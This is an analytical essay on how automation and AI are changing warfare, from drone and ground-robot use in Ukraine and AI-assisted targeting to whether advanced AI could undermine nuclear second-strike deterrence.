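Experts drew different lessons from the attack. Federico Borsari's analysis for CEPA, a think tank on European security, credits the attack's success to planning, creativity and deception. Michael Horowitz emphasises the low price, and the summary in *Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web Shows Future of Drone Warfare* describes such strikes as accessible to almost any state or militant group. The parts are clearly accessible, since Bondar estimates that each drone cost $600 to $1,000. It is much less clear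 that a typical militant group could run a secret network in an enemy country for 18 months.

However, planning for ten times as many drones would not have taken ten times as long. The same agents could have loaded more trucks, and with autonomous drones Ukraine would not have needed another thousand pilots. The best argument for taking the "few people" claim seriously is that a skilled team of fixed size could do far more damage if the number of pilots no longer limited it.

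### Support crews

A simple formula shows what autonomy would have to achieve. Suppose a force has *n* machines. It needs *F* people whatever its size, such as planners and commanders. It also needs *c* people to control each machine and *s* people to support each one by fuelling, loading and repairing it. The total is:

people = *F* + (*c* + *s*) × *n*

A force of 10,000 machines with 200 planners and commanders, one controller per machine and one support worker for every two machines needs 15,200 people. If the machines control themselves, *c* falls to zero and the force needs 5,200 people, but a force with ten times as many machines would still need 50,200. A few people could wield unlimited numbers of machines only if *s* also fell almost to zero. Lethal autonomy reduces *c*, but reducing *s* requires operational autonomy.

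In a 2013 online debate, one participant feared that killer robots would let a tyrant overpower a population with very few helpers. A critic replied that she was confusing lethal autonomy with operational autonomy. He argued that people must still fuel, load and launch a robot, and that a leader must still persuade them to do it. He added that a Predator, a large remotely operated drone, needs more people than a fighter aircraft.

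According to the US Air Force, an F-16 needed fewer than 100 people per mission, while keeping one Predator aloft for 24 hours took about 168. These figures seemed to prove him right, but another participant noticed that they cover very different amounts of flying, since an F-16 can stay up for only three or four hours.

| | F-16 | Predator |
|---|---|---|
| People | Fewer than 100 per mission | About 168 per 24 hours aloft |
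| Hours in the air | 3 to 4 | 24 |
| People per flight hour | Up to 25–33 | 7 |

By this measure the Predator needs roughly a quarter as many people as the F-16. The comparison slightly overstates the Predator's advantage, because an F-16's ground crew can send it up more than once a day. But to match the Predator, a crew of 100 would have to keep the F-16 flying for about 14 hours a day, or four missions.

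People per flight hour is the better measure for watching a road all day, while people per aircraft is more useful for a short raid or for fighting other aircraft. A Predator carries two small missiles and an F-16 can carry several tonnes of bombs, so one participant was wrong to infer that a drone fleet would be about six times as lethal because it could fly six times as long. The Predator's 168 people also include analysts who study its video, whose work is only partly about keeping a drone in the air.

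The participants also drew opposite conclusions because they were worried about different things. The critic asked whether a leader would still depend on other people, and he took the figure of 168 people per Predator in the air as evidence that a leader would. His opponents were concerned with how many people that would be, and they concluded from the figure of seven per flight hour that it would be fewer than before. Further automation could keep reducing the number for a long time before a leader no longer depended on anyone.

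### Pilots, crews and factories in Ukraine

The most informative recent figures come from Ukraine, which uses drones on a scale that nobody in the 2013 debate had seen. Zelensky said that Ukraine was making about 1,000 interceptor drones a day but had fewer operators than interceptors, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN. The interceptors are used against Shaheds, the long-range attack drones that Russia sends against Ukrainian cities. He wanted at least two interceptors for each Shahed and thought Ukraine should prepare for 1,000 Shaheds a day. That would mean launching at least 2,000 interceptors a day, so software that let one person handle several at once would be valuable immediately.

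The Unmanned Systems Forces, Ukraine's military drone branch, carried out more than 1.65 million combat missions in 358 days, or about 4,600 a day, according to prm.ua's *350,000 Targets Destroyed* (2026). If a crew of four (pilot, sensor watcher, engineer and commander) flew ten missions a day, 4,600 missions would take 1,840 people. Drones that needed neither pilot nor commander would halve that to 920. One watcher might then supervise many drones, but an engineer would still have to prepare by hand any drone that didn't leave the factory ready to fly.

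Machines have also begun to do some support work. UNITED24 Media reports that Ukrainian ground robots carried out 12,500 missions in May 2026, including ammunition deliveries and evacuations of the wounded. That is about 400 a day along a very long front. Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, said supply and procurement problems were holding the robots back. The robots spare soldiers some of the most dangerous journeys, but people generally still load them and steer them remotely.

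Many of Ukraine's drones fly only once. Disposable drones need no mechanics, so a military that relies on them can manage with a much smaller support crew at the front, though it needs larger factories. Ukraine awarded $7.5 billion in drone contracts in the first half of 2026, twice as much as a year earlier, according to the Kyiv Independent (2026).

Moving the work into factories can help a small group, because the people who make a weapon don't have to agree with how its eventual owner uses it, or even know. The owner can use weapons that other people made years ago, but only until the stockpile runs out. At 4,600 missions a day, a container of 82,700 disposable drones would be empty after 18 days, even if each could do the work of a Ukrainian drone. A few people might therefore be able to carry out one devastating attack long before they could fight a war or hold a country.

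### Could robots replace the support staff?

To keep fighting with few people, a force would need machines that could do the work of mechanics, loaders and factory workers. Planning and record-keeping may be easier to automate, since software alone can do them.

Robots would probably take over work in depots and factories first, because those places have good light and familiar parts and are usually away from the fighting. Changing a damaged engine beside a muddy road would be much harder for a robot.

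Long jobs also require much more reliability than short ones. If a repair has 20 steps and a robot completes each step 95 per cent of the time, it will finish the repair without a mistake only 36 per cent of the time. The figure would be higher if the robot could notice a mistake and try again, as a human mechanic does. A robot that can recover from its errors may therefore be more useful than one that makes slightly fewer.

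Repair robots also break. Suppose each technician, human or robot, can look after ten machines. A force of 10,000 machines then needs 1,000 human technicians. If robots do all the maintenance, it needs about 1,111 of them, because they must also maintain one another. If robots can do 60 per cent of the work and people do the rest, the force still needs about 425 human technicians. If robots can do 95 per cent, it needs about 55.

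These success rates are invented for illustration. The repairs left to people would also tend to be the hardest, such as diagnosing a new kind of fault, and might take much longer than average. But the calculation suggests that a force could cut most of its support staff well before robots became perfect. It would then depend on a few dozen specialists, each much harder to replace than an ordinary mechanic is today.

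## What has automation added on the battlefield so far?

Pilots in cellars and dugouts remotely operate nearly all the machines fighting in Ukraine. The war is therefore a test of both cheap remote control and software that takes over part of the pilot's job, and accounts of "AI warfare" often attribute the effects of remote control to the software. Separating the two requires comparing each result with whatever the machine replaced, which may be a howitzer, a crewed truck or the same drone with a person steering it all the way.

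### Drones and artillery

Ukraine's Defence Ministry says its drones killed or severely wounded 302,000 Russian soldiers between January and late October 2026. Rushton (2026), in *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*, reports that for September Ukraine counted 46,230 Russian soldiers killed or permanently put out of action, and attributed 32,739 of them, about 70 per cent, to drones. In the first year of the full-scale war, artillery caused most casualties, as it had in both world wars.

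These are one side's figures about its enemy. The ministry says it has video of every case, but Ukrainian units earn points for verified kills and exchange them for new equipment, so they have a reason to film and claim as many as they can. Drone strikes are also easier to film than artillery strikes because drones carry cameras. The true share for drones may be somewhat below 70 per cent, but the error would have to be very large for artillery to have the bigger share.

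Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, gave a higher figure of 95 per cent, but for drones' share of battlefield strikes, not casualties (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). Taken literally, the two figures would mean that the average shell or bomb strike hurts about eight times as many people as the average drone strike. More likely, the two counts use different definitions.

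Drones have also changed what armies can bring near the front. Rushton reports that the zone in which drones target anything that moves now reaches about 20 kilometres, and that Russia has largely stopped using tanks in assaults because a much cheaper drone would soon find and hit them.

Very little of what drones have added on the battlefield so far needed AI. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025, reports that in 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly two million it built that year. Yet Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence think tank, estimate that small drones were causing 60 to 70 per cent of the damage to Russian equipment by early 2025. Growth in the number of drones had mattered far more than any improvement in their software.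 The Australian Army Research Centre puts Ukrainian output at about 5,000 drones in 2022 and 4.5 million in 2025, a 900-fold increase.

### The last kilometre

Software has made its clearest difference at the end of a small attack drone's flight. Drones usually fail there because the video breaks up as they drop behind trees, the controls lag by up to two or three seconds, and Russian jammers drown out the radio signal within 200 or 300 metres of whatever they protect.

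Automatic final guidance works around this. The pilot flies to the area, finds a target and flips a switch. A small computer on the drone then tracks the patch of the image containing the target and steers towards it, with or without a radio link. It can lock on from about a kilometre away, well outside the jammer's range. Since the pilot chose the target, the drone is still semi-autonomous by the Pentagon's definition.

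The costs below are rough calculations from CSIS's hit rates for drones with and without this software. They assume a $600 drone and a $150 guidance kit. The drone price is the low end of Bondar's estimate for the drones used in the 2025 attack on Russian air bases. The kit price is an estimate by Max Makarchuk, head of AI at the Ukrainian government's defence technology accelerator.

| Who steers the final approach | Hit rate | Drones per hit | Cost per hit |
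|---|---|---|---|
| Typical pilot | 10–20% | 5–10 | $3,000–6,000 |
| Highly skilled pilot | 30–50% | 2–3.3 | $1,200–2,000 |
| Software, once a pilot has picked the target | 70–80% | 1.3–1.4 | $940–1,070 |

So the software helps an average pilot a great deal and an expert much less, which is also why published claims about the size of the gain differ. War Room (2025), a publication of the US Army War College, reports that accuracy rises from 30–50 per cent to around 80 per cent, using expert pilots as the baseline. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn the automated modes in half an hour to a day. An army that loses pilots faster than it can train them may value this quick training more than any money saved.

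CSIS's figures come from interviews with soldiers and with manufacturers, some of whom sell the kits. "Hit" is also a loose term, because the software brings the drone reasonably close to a tank but can't reliably find the weak spot in its armour.

Soldiers at the front were less impressed. In Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* (2025), a pilot called the technology raw and said it struggled with vehicles on uneven ground. Heorhii Volkov, who commands a drone unit, said it had trouble with trees and could mistake a shiny puddle for a vehicle. He found it most useful against targets that were already burning. In spring 2024, Ukrainian units had bought cheap guidance kits but received no training with them. They saw the kits miss, and by June they had mostly lost interest.

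Russia got around jamming without AI by attaching spools of fibre-optic cable to drones. The cable unwinds behind the drone in flight and carries the video and commands, so there is no radio signal to jam. Russian forces used these drones to help retake most of the ground that Ukraine had seized in Kursk in 2024. Vitaliy Goncharuk, who once chaired a Ukrainian government committee on AI, told Euromaidan Press that the cable had proved far more effective than AI targeting. The cable also lets a pilot keep a drone waiting on the ground for a target. In early 2026, according to the Institute for the Study of War, Russian crews were leaving fibre-optic drones beside supply roads and activating them when a vehicle came near.

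Fibre-optic cable and AI guidance both keep jamming from stopping a drone, so comparing them helps show how much the AI adds. A few kilometres of cable are enough where jamming is the only obstacle. But a skilled pilot must steer each cabled drone all the way to its target, which the AI software makes unnecessary.

Goncharuk's verdict may also be out of date. According to the newsletter Trench Art, Ukraine adopted AI guidance on a large scale for short-range drones in 2025 and for longer-range drones in 2026, and it has largely overcome the jamming that frustrated earlier pilots. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) reported that Russia also began serial production in May 2025 of Tyuvik, a light attack drone that homes in on a target after an operator has chosen it.

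Only about 10 per cent of Ukraine's long-range attack drones get through to well-defended targets in Russia, according to a RUSI study reported in Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*, and guidance can't help the drones that don't arrive. Ukraine copes by sending many drones and by looking for undefended sites or ones that any hit will set on fire.

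### Robots on the ground

In 2026, five Russian soldiers slipped through the lines near Dobropillya in eastern Ukraine and hid in a few small buildings. Ukrainian forces killed them with three aerial drones and two tracked robots armed with heavy machine guns, without sending infantry near. People controlled all five machines remotely (Noone, 2026, *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line*).

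People also controlled the machines in most of the war's celebrated robot battles. In December 2024 Ukraine attacked a Russian position near Lyptsi with dozens of human-steered ground robots and small drones. *'Not 300 but almost'* (Amir, 2026) reports that a single remotely controlled robot with a machine gun held a position for 45 days, two days at a time. In July 2026 an uncrewed boat landed an armed robot with software to help it aim on the Kinburn Spit, a strip of Russian-held coast that Ukrainian commandos had raided in person two years before.

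Attacks by robots alone can fail. In the autumn of 2026, Ukraine sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines without any soldiers, and Russian drones stopped them (Axe, 2026, *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*). Human infantry might have fared no better against those drones, but Ukraine lost machines rather than soldiers, and it is building tens of thousands more robots.

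Ground robots should be compared with soldiers doing the same work, which is mostly delivery. *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that about 95 per cent of robot tasks in Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade involve supply or evacuation and only 2 per cent involve combat. The brigade's robots carried 30 tons in January 2025 and 300 tons in a month a year later. Across Ukraine, monthly robot missions doubled between May and August 2026 to more than 25,000, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*.

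Bidochko describes a wounded soldier who lay trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. Russian forces or the terrain destroyed six robots sent to fetch him. The seventh travelled 64 kilometres and brought him back alive. Losing six robots to move one man is very wasteful, but robots allowed repeated attempts that nobody would have sent human rescue parties to make.

Ground robots have gained less from autonomy than aerial drones, because mud, craters and debris are harder to navigate than air. They depend on a steady link to their operators, and in Ukraine the satellite internet service Starlink often provides it. In February 2026 Starlink blocked Russian forces from using its terminals. This helped Ukraine's ground robots more than any algorithm did, and Robert Tollast of RUSI told Noone that Ukraine had held an advantage in ground robots since.

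### Choosing what to strike

AI may have changed headquarters more than weapons. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French think tank Ifri, concludes that AI in Ukraine has mainly sped up the sorting of drone video, satellite images and other data, while people still decide whether to kill.

The American version is Maven, a system that began as a Pentagon project to find objects in drone footage and now gathers many kinds of intelligence on one screen, where staff can pick a target and match it to a weapon. *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University, reports that about 20 people using Maven in US Army exercises could do targeting work comparable to that of some 2,000 staff in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That is a hundredfold reduction in staff, but ordinary networks and databases also improved over those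 two decades, and the comparison is between an exercise and a war. It is fairer to compare the same officer with and without the software. One officer told Bloomberg in 2024 that he could approve 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it.

At 80 an hour, he has 45 seconds for each. How much that matters depends on how often the software is wrong. Bloomberg reported that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven was right about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in snow.

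Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of Israel's military, said that its analysts used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that an AI system produced 100 a day in the 2021 conflict. Six intelligence officers described another system, Lavender, to the journalist Yuval Abraham for a 2024 article in the Israeli magazine +972. They said it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that a check of a sample had found it wrong about one time in ten. At that rate, about 3,700 people would have been wrongly marked. The officers also said that people sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The Israeli military disputed the account and said that such systems only help analysts, who must make their own checks.

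The largest reported use of AI so far came in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Washington Post reported that Maven, working with Anthropic's model Claude, had suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander, confirmed that his forces used AI to sift data and said that people would always decide what to shoot.

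AI was only part of what made the 1,000 strikes possible. The number of targets a force can hit in a day also depends on how many aircraft and missiles it has in range, and the United States had been studying Iran for decades. The software probably mattered more in the following days, when planners had to replace targets that had already been destroyed or had moved.

On the first day a strike also hit a girls' school in the town of Minab. Iranian officials said it killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The New York Times reported in March that a preliminary American inquiry had traced the strike to outdated intelligence data. The building had once belonged to the naval base next door. The reports did not establish that AI had played any part, but a system that turns a database into a list of coordinates will pass on any outdated entries faster than a person could.

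### AI pilots against human pilots

In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a contest in which AI programs fought simulated dogfights. The winner, built by a small company called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot five times out of five.

The simulation helped the program a good deal by giving it its opponent's exact position at every moment. A real pilot has to look for the other aircraft or rely on radar that may be jammed. The program won by flying straight at the human and firing at close range, which pilots avoid in training because a small mistake means a collision. Both sides had only guns, although modern fighter pilots usually try to shoot each other down with missiles from many miles away.

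Later tests dealt with some of this. In 2023 the US Air Force let AI fly a modified F-16 in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16 over California, and the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other. Safety pilots were on board but did not need to take over. The tests showed that the software could fly a real fighter safely through violent manoeuvres, but the Air Force did not publish a score, so they did not show that it was better than a person. In 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German company Helsing flew a Gripen fighter under AI control in mock combat beyond visual range. In one flight, the opponent was another real Gripen.

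The cleanest comparison used small drones, with people and software flying equivalent machines on the same course. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), Kaufmann and colleagues raced an autonomous quadcopter called Swift against three human champions. Swift won 15 of 25 races and recorded the fastest lap. But it had trained for that course, and it couldn't recover from a crash, whereas the human pilots sometimes could.

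All these contests measured skill at the controls, and the machines already match or beat excellent pilots at that. The opponent or the course was settled in advance, and the software never had to work out whether the aircraft ahead was hostile, or whether to fight at all with fuel running low and a tanker to protect. An air force would benefit from the software's flying skill even if people kept every other decision, since it takes years to train a fighter pilot.

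### Why better machines may not win battles

Stephen Biddle, an American scholar of war, has argued for three decades that how an army uses its forces matters more than their equipment. In *Military Power* (2004) he traces modern fighting methods to the First World War, when artillery and machine guns made it suicidal to cross open ground in a crowd. Armies that adapted learned to spread out, hide, dig in, move in small groups from cover to cover and use supporting fire to keep the enemy from shooting back. Weapons have since become far more lethal, but he argues that they do most of their damage to troops who don't do these things well.

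He had tested part of this idea on the 1991 Gulf War, in which American tanks destroyed Iraqi units while taking almost no losses. In *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) he used a computer simulation to refight one of the war's battles. When the simulated Iraqis avoided some of the mistakes the real ones had made, such as badly prepared positions, American losses rose sharply, even though the Americans kept all their advanced equipment. On this view, technology multiplies the effect of a skill gap and does much less when there is no gap.

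In 2023 Biddle applied the argument to Ukraine in *Back in the Trenches*, an essay for Foreign Affairs. He judged that drones had brought gradual rather than revolutionary change, and that the two sides' losses and gains looked much like those of the world wars.

The evidence since then is mixed. Drones have replaced artillery as the main killer and driven tanks out of assaults, a bigger change than Biddle's essay would lead one to expect. But both armies have responded as he would predict, by scattering into tiny groups and digging deeper, and neither has used its drones to break through and win. The failed guidance kits of 2024 also support him, because developers whose kits came with training blamed poor set-up and untrained users. But kits that work let a novice with a day's training hit more often than an expert. Hitting a target is a much narrower skill than running a battle, which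 is what Biddle has in mind, but one can't assume that software will never replace the broader skill too.

Jon Lindsay, a political scientist at Georgia Tech, describes a different limit in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023). AI makes predictions, in the broad sense of filling in missing information, such as whether a shape in a photograph is a tank. A prediction is useful only with good data and a settled judgment about what to do with the answer. A bank that screens card payments for fraud has both, because it has millions of similar past payments and everyone in the bank agrees that fraud is bad. Banks, courts and regulators maintain these conditions. War has no such shared framework. The enemy hides, lies and changes his habits, and people on the same side disagree about their aims. Lindsay therefore expects AI to work best in the parts of a military that most resemble an office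 or a warehouse.

Lyuba Shipovich, who runs a Ukrainian organisation that trains drone crews, told Euromaidan Press that AI targeting works best against fixed targets such as radars, 40 to 120 kilometres behind the front, where there are few friendly troops to hit by accident. It works worst in the woods, among moving vehicles and camouflage. An interceptor trained on how Russian drones fly may also fail when Russia makes them swerve.

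Automatic final guidance works in the violent last seconds of an attack because a pilot has just supplied the judgment by choosing the target, and because the data need to stay good only until impact. Its success therefore doesn't refute Lindsay's objection, which applies more as an army automates more of the pilot's choice. His argument is about how hard that next step will be, and it would weaken if AI became good at detecting stale data and ambiguous orders, as a competent officer does.

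### The pressure to let machines decide

Paul Scharre, who doubted the *Slaughterbots* scenario, is much more worried about what armies will do to keep up with one another. In his 2024 Foreign Affairs essay *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare*, he argues that militaries may give up human control without wanting to. Machines react faster than people, and large groups of them could coordinate in ways no human staff could manage. If one side lets its machines act without waiting for approval, the other must do the same or lose. Some Chinese military writers call the end point a "battlefield singularity", at which combat moves too fast for people to follow.

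Scharre compares this to the stock market, where automated trading helped wipe out nearly a trillion dollars of value in minutes on 6 May 2010. Prices mostly recovered the same afternoon. Regulators later strengthened the rules that halt trading when prices swing too far, but a war between two automated forces would have no regulator to halt it.

Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, predicted in 2025 that by 2027 armies would partly or fully remove people from the choice of targets. Some of this has already happened. Ships' guns like the Phalanx can choose targets without a person, and a shortage of interceptor pilots is pushing Ukraine in the same direction. With 2027 a few weeks off, the prediction looks early, at least for full removal. A September 2026 article by the news agency UNN, *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* ("Without GPS or constant communication"), concluded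 that AI could not yet fully replace the operator.

Scharre's argument is strongest where a delay of seconds decides who survives, as in defence against missiles and drones. It is weaker for decisions that take hours anyway. A general who spends an extra ten minutes deciding whether to attack a town loses little, because the fuel trucks need all night to get there. But a person who gives 80 approvals an hour has only 45 seconds for each, which suggests how speed can weaken human control without a formal decision to give it up.

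### What armed forces are building

Ukraine wants to take its soldiers out of direct combat altogether. Russia has far more people to lose, and Ukrainian officials told CSIS that replacing fighters with machines was a matter of national survival. Fedorov has called for an "Army of Robots", and the military has held a competition for new ground-robot designs. The military expects little from humanoid robots, which are heavy, expensive and prone to falling over.

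On 30 September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. According to Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, it would be the military's twelfth combatant command, on a level with the headquarters that run American operations in Europe or the Pacific. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes an internal memo of 30 November under which the Pentagon is to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and the command is to begin operating by 1 October. Congress has to authorise a new command of this kind, though according to the memo the defence secretary can delegate existing powers if legislation does not come.

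Despite the command's name, its approved mission is mostly about quantity and price. The command is to build and sustain "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and win "the cost exchange", meaning that the enemy should spend more on stopping a drone than the drone cost. That is a sensible lesson to draw from the war in Ukraine, where huge numbers of cheap machines did more than sophisticated ones. One of the memo's first deadlines, 4 December 2026, was for telling the Army, Navy and other services to set up careers in robotics, because the new machines will need many people to run them.

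## Could advanced AI overcome nuclear deterrence?

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, argue that disputes between nuclear powers depend less on which side is stronger than on which is more willing to risk nuclear war. Winter-Levy gave an example in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, shortly after the two wrote about AI and nuclear deterrence for Foreign Affairs. The United States has an economy about 15 times the size of Russia's and much stronger conventional forces, yet it has little power to make Russia give up anything Russian leaders consider vital.

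If that remains true, even the best robot army would be of limited use against Russia or China. But if AI could remove the risk of retaliation, a country with that AI could threaten other nuclear powers almost as freely as it can now threaten countries with no nuclear weapons. It could use far more of its military force, even though it might not be able to destroy any more than before.

### How a secure second strike works

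The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017) explains that planners protect nuclear weapons by hardening them, hiding them and having many of them. They harden a missile, for example, by putting it in a reinforced silo. The enemy knows where the silo is but needs almost a direct hit to destroy the missile.

Submarines rely on hiding. Radar barely penetrates seawater, so navies mostly have to listen for submarines, and modern ones are so quiet that they occasionally collide with each other. American missile submarines can roam tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean. Russia and China keep theirs nearer home, in protected waters known as bastions. According to *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025), aircraft, ships and attack submarines can threaten any American submarine that comes looking for the missile submarines there.

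Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks, which hide in tunnels or under netting and move at night or in cloudy weather. The United States has no such trucks because its leaders thought the public would not tolerate nuclear missiles on the highways.

Warning systems also let a country launch its missiles before the enemy's warheads land. Satellites detect the heat of a launch, and radars pick up the missiles later. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. Launching on warning would keep missiles from being destroyed in their silos, but a false alarm could start a war. A country with missile submarines at sea has less need to take that risk, because the submarines can retaliate later.

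The order to retaliate also has to reach the people who would carry it out. American nuclear command uses more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars and command posts. Some countries have prepared for losing their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automated system for retaliating if an attack cut off the leadership, and Russia reportedly still maintains it.

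### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

A splendid first strike destroys all of a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival can use them. Suppose the rival has 100 launchers, and the attacker has the same chance, *p*, of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all 100 is *p*¹⁰⁰.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
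|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 0.01 | 99% |

Even an attacker with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher would probably face retaliation. A surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads.

The higher success rates are more plausible for silos than they look. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, the political scientists who wrote the Belfer Center's brief, estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about 90 per cent by 2017. At the 2017 rate, two warheads would have a 99 per cent chance and three a 99.9 per cent chance, provided that the cause of one miss did not affect the other warheads.

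Independence is a strong assumption, because launchers share designs, bases, communications and routines. Suppose an attacker believes it has found a flaw common to all 100 launchers, and there is an 80 per cent chance that it is right. It can destroy each launcher with 99.9 per cent probability if it is right and 90 per cent if it is wrong. Averaged over both cases, each launcher has about a 98 per cent chance of being destroyed. The attacker has a 72 per cent chance of destroying all 100, compared with only 12 per cent if each launcher had the same average chance of being destroyed but the outcomes were independent.

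Soviet submarines had shared weaknesses of this kind. They were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to reach the open ocean. According to the Belfer Center, the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea during some periods of the Cold War. The Soviet Union still had missiles on land. A country gains more safety from adding a second kind of launcher than from adding more of the same kind, because underwater listening that exposes every submarine does not help find missiles carried on trucks.

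Attackers are vulnerable to common-cause failures too. In the example, the attacker has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong about the flaw, in which case about ten launchers survive. If the same software picks out every target, a decoy that fools it once may fool it everywhere. The attacker cannot measure this risk by rehearsing, because it cannot practise on a rival's real submarines.

The table also treats a single surviving launcher as complete failure. Most academic theorists would agree, since even a tenth of Russia's arsenal would devastate the United States. But American policy has long included "damage limitation", the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20 and that the ability to reduce the number is worth having. By that standard, a 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher looks much better. There is a 92 per cent chance that at most two of the 100 launchers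 survive, so an attacker whose defences could reliably stop two missiles might think its odds much better than the table suggests. Those defences would be little use against a surviving submarine with a full load of missiles.

### Finding submarines and trucks

In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Lieber and Press (2017) argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* that technology has since made it much harder to hide and protect nuclear weapons. Radar satellites, drones and ground sensors collect more data, and computers process it faster. Rose Gottemoeller (2021), who negotiated the New START treaty for the United States, warned that sensors everywhere, combined with big data analysis, could let an enemy reliably detect mobile missiles and submarines. She wrote that losing these forces could create dangerous pressure to escalate.

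AI is well suited to looking for truck-mounted missile launchers. The United States probably has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study, and China displays its launchers in parades, so there are plenty of pictures for training software. Even if the software only narrowed down the area where a launcher might be, the attacker would need fewer warheads to cover it.

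The country hiding the trucks can respond cheaply. It can put netting over roads, build decoys, drive the real trucks faster or, in a crisis, attack the satellites. Most of this needs no advanced technology, so a country well behind in AI could still do it.

Submarines are a harder problem, and experts disagree about whether AI could solve it. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues in detail that it could. He proposes a large fleet of satellites that would use radar to detect the faint wakes of submarines and lasers to look beneath the surface. Underwater drones would follow anything the satellites found. He thinks such projects have been possible but too expensive, and that AI could make them affordable.

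Eli Sanchez studied the same kinds of technology and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, finds that only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens for submarines, can improve detection, and only gradually. According to the abstract of a talk he gave at the MIT Laboratory for Nuclear Security and Policy, space-based sensors and lasers would need advances far beyond what is plausible in the foreseeable future. If he is right about the sensors, cheaper satellites don't help much, because adding more satellites that can't detect submarines doesn't improve detection. Pimpale's argument is stronger for underwater drones, where the obstacle is partly the huge number required.

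Stefanick adds that the defender can use the same technology. Sensors are easier to install and maintain near one's own coast than in distant waters that an enemy patrols, so he expects new devices to protect submarines more than they threaten them. He thinks missile submarines will remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond.

Asia Times reports a much bolder forecast that the oceans could become transparent in the mid-2030s. It also reports on Chinese articles that describe a system able to cut the survival rate of enemy submarines to 5 per cent. Two RUSI analysts cautioned that this would take many layers of connected sensors and probably a great deal of data about each submarine's signature. Even a 5 per cent survival rate would not make an attack safe, because with ten submarines at sea and independent outcomes, there would be a 40 per cent chance that at least one survived.

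AI could also help countries hide their nuclear forces. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues that AI may be a "fog of war machine" that makes military deception more effective. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts this view with fears of a disarming strike. An essay from the Modern War Institute describes hypothetical underwater drones that imitate the behaviour of missile submarines. Each convincing decoy would give an attacker another target to follow and, if the attacker couldn't tell it from a real submarine, another to destroy.

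### The price of missile defence

An attacker with good enough missile defences would not need to destroy every launcher. Those defences would have to track perhaps hundreds of missiles travelling at 20 times the speed of sound, pick out the warheads from among decoys and hit them in less than half an hour. Lalwani thinks American defences would probably stop a lone missile but would do far worse against a barrage. According to Winter-Levy, the United States is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and could perhaps block North Korea's long-range missiles, but certainly not Russia's.

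AI could help predict a missile's path and distinguish warheads from decoys. But software learns to recognise decoys by training on examples, and rivals have good reason to hide their decoys or stage misleading tests.

Pimpale focuses more on how AI could affect costs. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the country building the shield will lose a spending race. Pimpale thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture. He argues that much of the cost of aerospace products is office work. At the rocket companies Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of spending, and finance, legal work and other administration take another 21 or 22 per cent.

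Even if AI did all of that work for free, the remaining 31 to 51 per cent of the cost would still have to be paid, so costs would fall only two- or threefold. A tenfold saving would also require cheaper parts and factory engineering, which Pimpale also expects. That saving would only bring the $10 million interceptor down to the price of the missile. His example of a $100,000 interceptor would require a hundredfold saving.

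Equal prices might be enough for a country much richer than its rival. But the rival can add decoys, which are cheaper than missiles, and would have time to do so. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a sceptical forum post, points out that the Trump administration itself estimates that Golden Dome, its planned missile shield, will take three years to build. That is long enough for a rival to build more warheads or sabotage the project.

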